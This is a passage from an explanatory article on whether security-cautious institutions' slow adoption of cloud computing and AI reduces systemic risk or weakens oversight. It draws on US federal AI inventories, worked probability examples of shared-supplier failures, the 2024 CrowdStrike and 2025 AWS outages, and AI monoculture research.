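# Slow adoption of cloud computing and AI by security-cautious institutions: does it reduce systemic risk or weaken oversight?

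## What slow, security-minded adoption is, and the two claims about it

Slow, security-minded adoption is the habit of taking up new computing technology later than most comparable private firms, mainly for reasons of security, safety or law. It is common among armed forces, intelligence agencies, hospitals, banks and bank regulators. A "cautious late adopter" is any institution with this habit. These institutions often require formal approval before they use a new technology. In the United States, for instance, a cloud service sold to the federal government goes through a programme called FedRAMP for a security authorization, a formal decision that a product is safe enough for an institution's data.

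People disagree about whether slow, security-minded adoption makes everyone else safer. Some argue that it does, because a fault in a new technology cannot stop an institution that does not run on it. Others worry that an institution that stays away from a technology may lose the ability to judge it. The dispute mostly concerns cloud computing, from about 2011 onward, and AI.

Cloud computing means renting computing over a network instead of owning the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes it as on-demand access to a shared pool of servers, storage and applications that a customer can take up and release with very little effort. This became the US government's standard wording. Because customers share the pool, many of them may depend on one supplier.

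General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as summarising a file or writing code. An AI agent also takes actions, such as operating other software, with limited human oversight. Both descriptions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for governments. Cloud computing and AI increasingly come from the same companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, noted in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some global technology firms now sell both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them.

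### Shallow and deep adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses "adoption" for the decision to use a technology and "diffusion" for the wider social process by which its use spreads. Adoption can commit an institution to very little or to a great deal. In shallow adoption, staff use an assistant to draft or search and could easily return to their old methods. In deep adoption, a process or decision depends on the system, as when software ranks benefit claims or sorts threat reports, and the office would have to rebuild its work to do without it. Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes a similar distinction between individual employees with AI assistants and institutions that automate their processes.

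US reporting rules roughly follow this distinction. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report twenty everyday uses collectively, including first drafts, meeting transcripts and code generation. Agencies must list each "high-impact" use separately, which broadly means one whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. The fit is imperfect because the everyday list also includes running security controls on information systems, a use that can be deeply embedded in those systems.

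The two forms move at very different speeds, so an agency can adopt one quickly and the other slowly. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a senior budget official's statement that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. High-impact uses made up only 12% of that year's inventory. Caution can also mean limiting which models are used. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that the National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously.

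### Operator, buyer, overseer

An institution can operate a technology, buy it with a large enough budget to bargain over terms, or oversee others who use it. Large public bodies usually have more than one of these roles, and delaying adoption does not affect every role in the same way.

A hospital that declines for two years to let AI read its scans gains as an operator, because other hospitals find the faults first and its own radiology department keeps working when the AI supplier's service fails. But the hospital is also responsible for what its staff do. If doctors meanwhile paste patient notes into a public chatbot, the delay has made those notes harder to protect. This is shadow use, meaning staff use of a technology that their institution has not approved and does not record.

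A defence ministry that delays adopting AI keeps immature models away from classified networks. Before it signs a contract, it can also walk away or demand inspection rights as a condition of signing. That advantage may shrink with time. Vaintrob expects frontier AI development to concentrate in fewer hands, which would leave governments with less bargaining power, and a ministry without experienced staff will struggle to compare products.

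Bank supervisors are public authorities that examine banks and can require changes. They hold confidential data on every bank they oversee, so they have good reason to keep it out of an outside company's AI model. Supervisors use less AI than the banks they examine, but waiting does not protect them from the risks of AI in the banking system, because the banks decide how much AI the system uses.

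### The two claims, premise by premise

Both claims concern systemic risk, a term with several meanings. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) after the financial crisis. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. It adds that institutions too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they get into trouble at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term much more broadly, for any risk that comes from the wide deployment of AI across society, including job losses. Here the term has its financial sense, extended to cover hospitals and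 government. It means the risk that many institutions fail together, or that one failure spreads and stops an essential service.

The brake claim runs as follows.

1. A fault in a technology, or in its supplier, directly stops only the institutions that depend on it when the fault strikes.
2. New technology carries more undiscovered faults than established technology, and early users discover many of them.
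3. A late adopter does not yet depend on the new technology, still has a working way to do its job, and can learn from what went wrong elsewhere.
4. Therefore delay by some institutions makes failures that spread across many institutions rarer or smaller.

The argument depends most on its third premise. An old system may be decaying, or may depend on a single supplier of its own, in which case the institution has swapped one exposure for another. The first premise, with the word "directly", also leaves out indirect exposure. A hospital with no AI still suffers if the company that processes its payments relies on a model that fails. Delay also has to end, and if the late adopters all wait for the same approval and then move together to the same product, they all lose its protection at once. Relatedly, Vaintrob argues that slow adoption today raises the odds of a rush after a crisis, when agencies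 have less time for testing and cut corners.

The blind spot claim uses two more terms. Expertise is staff knowledge of how a technology works and fails. Visibility is access to the data, logs, documents or models that show what a system is doing.

1. An institution can oversee a technology only if it has both expertise and visibility.
2. Staff gain expertise largely by working with the technology. An organisation's ability to understand and apply outside knowledge, its "absorptive capacity", depends on what its people already know.
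3. Some visibility comes only with use or purchase, such as a customer's logs or a contractual right to see test results.
4. A late adopter therefore has less of both, while the firms and staff it answers for press ahead.
5. Therefore delay leaves it unable to see or understand something it is responsible for.

Vaintrob gives a strong version, in which AI companies and their systems take consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Whether the argument holds depends on premises 2 and 3 and on how deep the adoption is. A regulator can hire people who learned the technology elsewhere and test models in a laboratory without using them in its own work, and a law can compel disclosure from firms whose products the regulator never buys. But a supervisor whose staff draft letters with a chatbot has adopted AI and learned almost nothing about how a bank's lending model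 goes wrong.

Adoption can also weaken an institution's oversight. Vaintrob, who favours faster adoption, lists growing reliance on AI among the factors that may weaken government oversight of AI companies. At the US Agriculture Department, the pressure comes from staffing. Will quotes the department's IT programme manager, Rudolf Rojas, calling a human check on AI work "untenable" after budget cuts. Rojas wants tightly restricted agents to do the work on monitored networks and report back. A department in that position may use a lot of AI with few people able to spot its mistakes.

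The two arguments are compatible. One concerns how failures spread, and the other concerns what an institution knows. A supervisor can be well insulated from a supplier's outage but poorly informed about the banks exposed to it. That lack of knowledge can also add to systemic risk if it lets a common weakness build up across those banks.

### Expertise without visibility, and the reverse

A supervisor can have expertise in AI without being able to see how the firms it oversees use it, although advocates of faster adoption tend to treat the two as a single benefit of using the technology. The FSB surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and concluded that their monitoring of AI was at an early stage. Authorities found it especially hard to track dependence on outside suppliers and the chance that similar models push markets in the same direction, because data were scarce and the systems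 opaque. A supervisor could employ many machine-learning engineers and run AI in its own offices and still not know which banks rent the same model. A reporting requirement would provide that information, but only somewhat more than a third of the authorities with supervisory powers had AI reporting in place.

The opposite case is an agency that has every log and document its contract allows but nobody who can interpret them. US agencies look vulnerable to this. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses whose development agencies described in 2025, while the government had posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise since the start of that year. An institution that lacks expertise has to hire or train people, while one that lacks visibility needs contract terms or legal powers. Adoption probably helps more with expertise than with visibility.

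### Who is slow: the US federal record

Those last figures come from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) by Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, a Washington research institute. It is the best current picture of uneven adoption inside one government. Wirtschafter compared the AI inventories that agencies filed for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and also drew on federal job listings from 2016 to March 2026, official memoranda, industry comments to the White House and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies.

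Reported uses rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, and the number of reporting agencies from 21 to 41. Use stayed concentrated. Five large agencies accounted for 65.5% of all uses in 2023, 51.7% in 2024 and 52.5% in 2025, though the membership of the five changed. Brookings gives these figures by size of agency:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large agencies' share of all uses | 69% | 76% |
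| Average uses, large agency (over 15,000 staff) | 114 | 211 |
| Average uses, midsize agency (1,000–14,999) | 32 | 48 |
| Average uses, small agency (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 |

The trend is real but weaker than it looks. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump reflected new reporting of research projects, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, the large agencies' share rises from about 69% to about 73%. Estimates of total growth also depend on the 2024 baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% and Brookings gives 69%, mainly because GovExec starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Wirtschafter's percentages imply about 2,130.

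Agencies report on themselves, and some listed the same tool several times or gave it different risk ratings in different offices. A larger gap is that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report at all, so the best data on delay omit the institutions with the strongest security reasons for it. Those institutions would not necessarily be the slowest adopters. Vaintrob attributes 70–90% of federal AI contracts to the Defense Department, and the Pentagon has since moved from restricting generative AI to mass use.

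The first reason Wirtschafter gives for civilian agencies' lag is a shortage of skilled people. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government advertised from 2016 mentioned AI, though the yearly share had reached about 8% in 2024, before the workforce cuts of 2025. Interviewees described a risk-averse culture in which pilots succeeded when a supervisor explicitly allowed experimentation. Budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, too early to predict what AI will be able to do. Security authorizations are designed for software that changes little after approval, and a law on government paperwork can delay agencies' collection of user feedback by six to nine months. Public distrust makes visible uses of AI harder to defend. Vaintrob gives some of the same reasons and adds old equipment and undigitised records.

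Only some of this delay comes from caution. The risk-averse culture and the authorization rules reflect caution, but a missing engineer or a slow budget delays a harmless scheduling tool just as long as a dangerous one. The reason for the delay matters less to the brake claim as a whole than to its learning part, since a fault cannot directly stop a system that an agency has not installed. An agency that waits in order to study other people's failures may adopt better later, while one that waits because it has no staff will probably adopt late and unprepared.

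### The selection problem

It is tempting to test the two claims by comparing early adopters with late ones. The trouble is that institutions do not fall into these groups at random. Early adopters tend to be larger and richer, with more skilled staff, and those advantages affect how well they oversee technology and how often they fail, whether or not they adopt anything. In rough form:

observed gap = effect of adopting early + gap that size, money and skill would have produced anyway

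Wirtschafter says of her own data in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* that differences between agencies partly reflect mission and risk, but that experimentation also takes capacity and resources, which some agencies have more of than others. The raw counts also exaggerate the contrast because they don't adjust for the number of staff. A department with 100,000 staff has far more places to use AI than a commission with 300.

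For the blind spot claim, the bias probably makes early adoption look more beneficial than it is, because some of the skill attributed to adoption was there beforehand. Adoption also builds skill, which makes the next adoption easier, as Vaintrob argues, so the causation probably runs both ways. For the brake claim, the bias could go in either direction. Delay can look dangerous because a poor hospital with ageing equipment may have frequent outages unrelated to its late adoption, or safe because a nuclear weapons agency that adopts slowly is also heavily guarded.

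Better evidence would come from following one institution before and after it adopts, or from comparing similar institutions whose adoption differed because of an event outside their control, such as an approval date or a funding lapse. Even then, the result would hold only for the depth of adoption and the role studied. If a bank keeps operating through a cloud outage because it had not yet moved its payments to the cloud, that is some evidence about slow adoption by operators, but very little about whether the bank's supervisor understood the risk.

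## Shared suppliers and failures that strike many institutions at once

The argument that slow adoption reduces systemic risk is strong when many institutions rely on the same supplier, software or AI model. One fault can then affect them all, while institutions that stayed away keep working and may take on some of the others' customers or patients. A single bank that stays open through a cloud outage makes little difference to the wider system.

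Defenders of shared suppliers reasonably reply that a large supplier usually runs computers better than a small hospital can, so each customer should fail less often. A small calculation shows how both sides can be right.

### Ten institutions and one supplier

Suppose that ten institutions each run their own systems, and that each has a 2% chance of failing in a given period, independently of the rest. On average 0.2 of them fail. The chance that exactly k fail is

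P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k institutions out of ten. Adding up the cases from five to ten gives about 0.0000007, or 1 in 1.3 million.

Now all ten institutions move to one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing. The average number of failures halves to 0.1. But the ten now fail together or not at all, so the chance that five or more fail in the same period is 1 in 100, more than 13,000 times what it was.

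If six stay out, the supplier can bring down only four. A mass failure then needs at least one of the six to fail in the same period, which has a chance of 1 − 0.98^6, or 11.4%. Multiplying by the supplier's 1% gives about 1 in 900. (Five of the six could also fail by themselves while the supplier works, but this is about as likely as winning a lottery.)

Each of the six institutions that stayed out fails twice as often as it would as a customer, which raises the average number of failures to 0.16, compared with 0.1 if everyone had joined. The gain goes to patients or depositors who need some part of the group to keep working. An institution that looked only at its own reliability would join. The protection is also fragile, because if one of the six joins, five institutions share the supplier and the chance of a mass failure returns to 1 in 100.

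The example rests on several assumptions, and most of them fail somewhere in practice.

- Systems that institutions run themselves fail independently. Often they do not, because institutions buy the same software. If a flaw in some common program stopped all ten once in a thousand periods, the chance of a mass failure with no shared supplier at all would be about 1 in 1,000. Ageing software can have common faults of this kind too.
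- The supplier fails completely or not at all. Large clouds usually fail in part, so 1 in 100 overstates the danger of a supplier with a 1% chance of some outage.
- Customers have no faults of their own once they move. In fact they still configure and secure their own systems. If each kept a 1% chance of its own error, average failures would climb back to about 0.2, and the group would have taken on the risk of a mass failure for nothing.
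- Institutions that stay out do not depend on the supplier through anyone else. This is the weakest assumption, and a later part of this section tests it.
- Every failure counts the same and none spreads. A bank that cannot send payments can leave other banks short of cash.

The 2% and 1% are invented, but real failures at single institutions are common enough to matter. MoneyAge's *Millions of banking customers hit by 'month' of IT outages* (2025) reports figures from the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee for nine large banks and building societies. Between January 2023 and February 2025, they had at least 158 IT failures lasting a total of 803 hours, an average of about five hours per failure. The totals do not separate a bank's own faults from its suppliers'.

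### Ordinary losses favour the cloud

The half of the calculation in which average failures fall has some statistical support. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), started from 115,415 cyber incidents in a commercial database. The incidents include accidents as well as attacks, and 86% of them took place in the United States. Most entries give no cost, and the researchers' cloud data cover only some sectors, which left 3,228 incidents to analyse. They then estimated

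log(cost) = a + b₁ × firm size + b₂ × linked incidents + b₃ × malicious + b₄ × cloud + effects for year and type of incident

"Linked incidents" counts the losses that trace back to the same event. "Cloud" is the percentage of businesses in the firm's sector that bought cloud services, from OECD data. The estimate for b₄ was −0.015, so each extra percentage point of cloud use in a sector was associated with costs about 1.5% lower. Cloud use ranged from 18% in hotels and restaurants to 54% in information and communication, so the estimate implies costs roughly 40% lower at the top of that range than at the bottom.

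That is a large effect, but the study's design cannot show that cloud use caused it. The researchers did not know whether any particular firm used cloud services. Because every firm in a sector has the same cloud figure, they also had to leave out their usual adjustment for differences between sectors, so the coefficient includes the effect of anything else that sets cloud-heavy sectors apart. Skill is an obvious candidate, since three quarters of information and communication firms employed IT specialists, against about a tenth of hotels and restaurants, and the same paper finds that incidents cost less in skilled sectors. The OECD figures also leave out the United States, where most of the incidents happened.

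A second regression, which again adjusted for sector, found that the cost of incidents hitting several firms rose less with each linked incident in sectors that used more cloud. This is weak evidence against the brake claim, because half of the incidents had no more than two linked losses and the regression measures the cost to one firm at a time. An outage that cost each of 500 firms a modest sum would appear as 500 low-cost incidents. The benefit also looks smaller for banks. When the researchers let the cloud effect differ for finance, it was weaker there, and the general cloud coefficient was no longer distinguishable from zero.

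The paper warns that cloud dependence is "likely to increase tail risks", meaning rare and extreme losses. This is an inference from the concentration of the cloud market, the possibility that several cloud suppliers run the same flawed operating system, and an earlier article by other economists. The cloud results did not materially change when the researchers repeated their regressions at different points in the range of costs, up to the 90th percentile. That offers little reassurance, because the failure of a major cloud supplier would fall in the top tenth of costs, which they did not test separately. The median incident cost about $100,000, and the largest cost $4 billion.

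Hospital data also suggest that cloud adoption reduces ordinary losses. Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, compared hospitals' use of cloud applications with recorded data breaches from 2011 to 2017 and found, preliminarily, that adoption made breaches less likely. They partly addressed the selection problem with a control function, which estimates why some hospitals adopt and corrects the breach estimate for it. The study is good evidence against the fear of leaks, a common reason for staying off the cloud. But a breach exposes records and need not stop a hospital from treating patients, so the study does not show whether hospitals fail at the same time.

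### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack, and Windows machines around the world crashed. The software ran on more than a million devices in US healthcare, according to Advisory Board (2024). Hospitals cancelled appointments and operations and went back to paper, Mathews (2024) reported in *Doctors revert to pen and paper after CrowdStrike’s outage hits hospitals*.

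A later study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* found disrupted services at at least 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Of the 1,098 services with a measurable disruption, 239 were for patients, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research. The figures cover only digital services, so they give a minimum number of affected hospitals and don't measure harm to patients.

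The CrowdStrike outage was a mass failure among institutions that ran their own computers. A hospital that had refused the cloud and kept all its records on site still went down if its Windows machines ran CrowdStrike. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption Across Industries* (2024) traced the crash to a single content update for Windows and noted that Mac and Linux machines escaped. Some large organisations were unaffected. Healthcare Brew's *What healthcare leaders learned from the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) describes one, Chapters Health System, a non-profit with 74 locations.

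Institutions were protected from the CrowdStrike failure by using different software, not by adopting software slowly. CrowdStrike was an established product, and the fault arrived in an update to machines that already had it, so an institution that had waited a few years before buying it would have been no safer that day. Caution may even have raised exposure, since security-minded institutions are likely customers for security software. Holding back each update until others had run it for a day or two would have helped, but this delay is also risky, because a security update may be what keeps out an attacker that night.

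The hardest-hit health systems relied on backup procedures while staff restored machines by hand. A late adopter may have an advantage in such a failure if its staff still know how to run a ward on paper.

### Amazon, October 2025

The second outage started inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud supplier. AWS has up to 30% of the world market, ahead of Microsoft with about 20% and Google with 13%, according to an estimate in Retail Banker International. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the sequence of events in unusual detail.

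DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services run. To reach it, a program looks up its address in the internet's directory, the domain name system. Amazon updates that address automatically. One program writes plans listing the machines that should answer, and three copies of a second program, working independently for safety, apply the plans. That night one copy ran very slowly and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out stale plans, then deleted the old plan. This left the address pointing to nothing, and engineers had to step in because the automation could not repair it.

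Amazon restored the address in under three hours. By then, its system for starting new virtual servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and the delays disrupted the equipment that spreads traffic between servers. The last effects ended about fourteen and a half hours after the start. The fault occurred because redundant copies that Amazon had built into the system interfered with one another.

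Customers could not reach banks including Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which came back after several hours, according to IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. In Australia, ANZ bank customers had trouble on and off for much of the day. The UK tax authority also lost services.

This was a modest event for the banking system. Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland belong to one group, and the disruption lasted several hours, close to the average for the 158 ordinary failures at UK banks. It shows that one supplier's fault can reach banks on two other continents within hours. The brake claim is mostly about a larger event, in which half a country's banks fail at once, and nobody has yet measured one.

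Some customers who escaped the outage were still using Amazon. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy. Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still reach those copies, though data took longer than usual to travel to and from Virginia. Other regions mostly worked, but some customers there could not sign in to their Amazon accounts. For about an hour and a half, some users of Amazon's data warehouse in every region could not run queries, because a defect made the product depend on a service in Virginia. A customer that chose a European region and set everything up properly could still have depended on Virginia without knowing it.

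### The same model in many institutions

If many banks rent the same AI model and it goes offline, the result resembles the Amazon outage. AI also adds a risk that the cloud cases lack, because institutions that use the same model can make the same mistake while everything appears to work and nobody sends out an alert.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that hire in turn from one pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next candidate on the same list. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it sometimes finds a strong candidate whom the algorithm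 ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, at some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both used their human evaluators.

The algorithm in this model never breaks down and is more accurate, but sharing it removes the second opinion. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, independently of each other, so both refuse only 1%. If both switch to the same algorithm, which wrongly refuses 6%, each lender makes fewer mistakes, but 6% of sound applicants can now borrow from neither. As with the ten institutions, joining makes sense for each firm but harms the group. This result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than people, since a near-perfect one would be worth sharing.

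Tests on real systems partly support this. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), found that systems trained on the same data more often failed the same individuals. When systems shared a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. So two banks that rent the same model may still get different errors if each adapts it enough.

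For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms from October 2025 to January 2026 about which suppliers they use. "Fintechs" are newer firms built around software.

| Share of firms using | All firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google models | 57% | 64% | 47% |
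| Anthropic models | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| No foundation model | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Amazon cloud | 46% | 57% | 29% |
| Microsoft cloud | 29% | 19% | 43% |
| Google cloud | 24% | 28% | 19% |
| Own premises or local cloud | 24% | 16% | 35% |

Traditional institutions, the more cautious half of the industry, look a little less exposed than fintechs because they use each of the big model suppliers less and keep more computing on their own premises. But nearly two thirds of them use OpenAI, and they cluster on Microsoft while fintechs cluster on Amazon, so they have partly exchanged one shared supplier for another.

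The percentages add up to far more than 100 because firms could name several suppliers. The average firm named 2.6 of the ten model suppliers for which the survey gives counts, and about one of the three big clouds. A firm may therefore find it easier to replace a model than a cloud, if it uses its models as substitutes and not for separate jobs. The sample leans towards smaller firms and, because taking part was voluntary, probably towards keen ones.

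How heavily firms depend on a model matters even more than how many use it, because an outage is dangerous mainly where a process cannot run without the model. The most common uses in the survey were mostly internal, such as process automation and software engineering, but 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk. Some of those systems will use older methods unrelated to the models behind chatbots. The 76% figure is therefore an upper limit on how much of the industry one supplier could halt, and the true number is probably much lower for now.

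Late adopters can limit monoculture by supplying independent judgement, which in the hiring model has value even when it is worse. This works only if the judgement is in fact independent. When loan officers at a bank with no approved AI quietly ask a public chatbot about hard cases, this shadow use makes the bank part of the monoculture, and the bank has no record of it.

### Dependence through vendors

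The strongest objection to the claim that slow adoption reduces systemic risk is that cautious institutions can be exposed indirectly. A hospital with no cloud contract still buys its scheduling, payroll and laboratory software from vendors that may run on Amazon's cloud.

In the worked example, suppose the supplier's failure has a 10% chance of stopping each of the six institutions that stayed out, because one of their vendors depends on it. The chance of a mass failure then rises from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 190. If the chance of stopping each one is 25%, the chance of a mass failure is about 1 in 120, and staying out barely lowers the risk. Protection falls this quickly because the supplier's failure already stops four institutions, and a fifth is enough for a mass failure. If the group could lose seven members before anyone suffered, modest indirect dependence would do much less harm.

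The CrowdStrike outage happened partly this way. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, told Becker's Hospital Review that the outage had not affected its own software (*Global IT outage disrupts Epic EHR access*). Some hospitals still lost access to Epic because the workstations or data centre software that staff used to reach it had crashed, so a hospital could have examined Epic thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

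Few institutions can trace such chains, and their overseers may be no better able to. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records a hearing two weeks after the Amazon outage, at which the chair said the top three suppliers provide 73% of UK cloud services. She asked whether some part of the Treasury could find out where financial firms hold their data. The minister, Lucy Rigby, said she would be "very, very surprised" if it could not, and agreed to confirm this in writing. An institution that has avoided a supplier without checking whether its vendors use it does not know whether it is safe. The brake claim therefore depends on institutions having some of the visibility that late adopters lack under the blind spot claim.

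### Several suppliers instead of delay

Another objection is that shared dependence is dangerous but delay is not the remedy, because institutions could spread themselves across several suppliers and keep the better reliability. We can test this with the same ten institutions, assuming each supplier has an independent 1% chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Average failures | Five or more fail | All ten fail |
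|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs its own systems | 0.20 | 1 in 1.3 million | almost never |
| One supplier for all ten | 0.10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One supplier for four, six stay out | 0.16 | 1 in 900 | almost never |
| Two suppliers, five customers each | 0.10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three suppliers, with four, three and three customers | 0.10 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1 million |

Using two suppliers instead of one makes it more likely that five institutions will fail together, because either supplier could cause it, but makes a total collapse very unlikely. Using three suppliers leads to fewer failures on average, and fewer mass failures, than having six institutions stay out. In theory, then, using more suppliers works better than delaying adoption, which provides some diversity but does so inefficiently.

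The benefit depends on the suppliers failing independently. If all three share a component whose failure stops them together once in a thousand periods, the chance of a mass failure becomes about 1 in 770, no better than with the six holdouts. The BIS researchers gave a common operating system as an example of such a component. CrowdStrike's software was another, since it crashed machines regardless of who owned the building they were in.

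AI suppliers may be less independent than cloud suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A bank that keeps a second model in reserve is well covered if its main supplier goes offline, but much less protected against a misjudgement that both models share. People who still do the work themselves are a better safeguard against shared misjudgements than a second model.

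Using several suppliers also takes skill. InfoQ (2025) reported that the Amazon outage set off a debate about running in several regions and about leaving the public cloud altogether. A bank gains from a second supplier only if it can switch a service over, which means building the service twice and rehearsing the change. If it puts payments on one cloud and customer records on another, either supplier can stop part of its business. Institutions that adopt late because they lack engineers are poorly equipped to build and rehearse a backup, so staying off a shared supplier may be the only kind of diversity they can manage.

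Governments can also try to make the supplier itself less likely to fail. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* describes the rules under which the Bank of England and two other regulators have overseen Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties" since 13 July 2026. The regulators can demand information, assess resilience and enforce rules. In the worked example, oversight would have to cut the supplier's chance of failure from 1% to about 0.11% to protect the group as well as the six holdouts do. A cut that large would be hard to achieve through inspection, but it would protect the group without any institution having to delay adoption.

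The regime was slow to take effect. The Treasury had held the power to designate suppliers since January 2025, according to Computer Weekly (2025), but had designated none when Amazon's cloud service failed that October. The regime also covers only services to financial firms, not those to hospitals or the tax authority. The Treasury Committee had recommended designating critical AI suppliers as well as cloud companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). But OpenAI, which three quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey use, was not among the first four suppliers designated.

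## Waiting for others to go first: the CIA, the Pentagon and the cloud

Avoiding a shared supplier protects an institution only until it starts using that supplier. Waiting can also bring a benefit that outlasts the delay, because later users can avoid the faults that early users find in a new system. This benefit is largest when adoption is hard to reverse. For example, an agency that has moved its records into one supplier's cloud and rewritten its software to suit that cloud must redo much of that work to leave.

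### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose that a new system would last five years. If it is sound, it yields 10 a year. If it has a serious flaw, which is 30% likely, it yields nothing and costs the institution 100. (The units could be millions of dollars.) An institution that adopts now can expect

0.7 × (5 × 10) − 0.3 × 100 = 5

Now suppose it waits a year while others use the system and bring any flaw to light. It then adopts only if the system is sound, with four years of use left:

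0.7 × (4 × 10) = 28

Waiting gives up one year's yield, worth 7 on average, and avoids an expected loss of 30.

The result depends on how much the institution loses if the system is flawed. If backing out of a flawed system meant a loss of 20 instead of 100, adopting now would be worth 29, slightly more than waiting. So the case for waiting is strong for an intelligence archive but weak for a drafting assistant that staff could easily stop using.

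The 28 also depends on other people. If every institution waits, nobody finds the flaw, and a year later the choice is the same except that a year of use has gone:

0.7 × (4 × 10) − 0.3 × 100 = −2

A sensible institution would now reject the system, although adopting it at the start was worth 5. Each institution would have gained by going first, but would have gained more if another had. Security agencies are prone to this problem because few other institutions resemble them. By 2012 many companies had used Amazon's public cloud for years, but the agencies could not learn from this how a copy would work when sealed off from the internet and full of secret files.

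Finally, suppose that other users do reveal every flaw, but the waiting institution recognises only half of them as a problem for its own plans. It then adopts a flawed system 15% of the time:

0.7 × (4 × 10) − 0.15 × 100 = 13

If the institution recognises a share r of the flaws, waiting is worth 30r − 2, which beats adopting at once only when r is above about 23%. This calculation still favours waiting, because it assumes the institution never mistakes a sound system for a flawed one. If it missed half the flaws and rejected a quarter of the sound systems, waiting would be worth 6, barely more than adopting at once.

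### Why some institutions learn less from waiting

An institution can miss a flaw that others have already found because accounts of failures are often vague, technical or about a different set-up. Working out whether the same failure could happen at the institution takes absorptive capacity, a term that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They argued that firms gain much of the knowledge this requires as a by-product of their own research.

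To test the idea, Cohen and Levinthal combined figures on research spending by US manufacturers with a survey of research managers. If firms could use outside knowledge without effort, they could cut their own research whenever there was plenty of other people's to draw on. Instead, firms tended to spend more on research where outside knowledge was harder to learn, for instance where it came from basic science rather than applied fields closer to their products. This fits the theory that firms pay for research partly to be able to learn from others. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured spending rather than learning, and it concerned manufacturers competing for profit.

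Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it loses the knowledge it needs to see what it is missing. In the example, the share r would then fall during the wait. If an institution recognised half the flaws at the start but only a fifth by the time it had to choose, waiting would be worth 4, less than adopting at the start.

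### The CIA's contract with Amazon

The CIA moved early for a security agency, though Amazon had been selling cloud services to companies since 2006. The agency asked for bids in June 2012 and, on 14 February 2013, signed a contract of up to ten years with Amazon Web Services on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and rules on contract disputes, described the terms in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). Amazon was to install and run a copy of its public cloud on government premises for at most $600 million over the first period.

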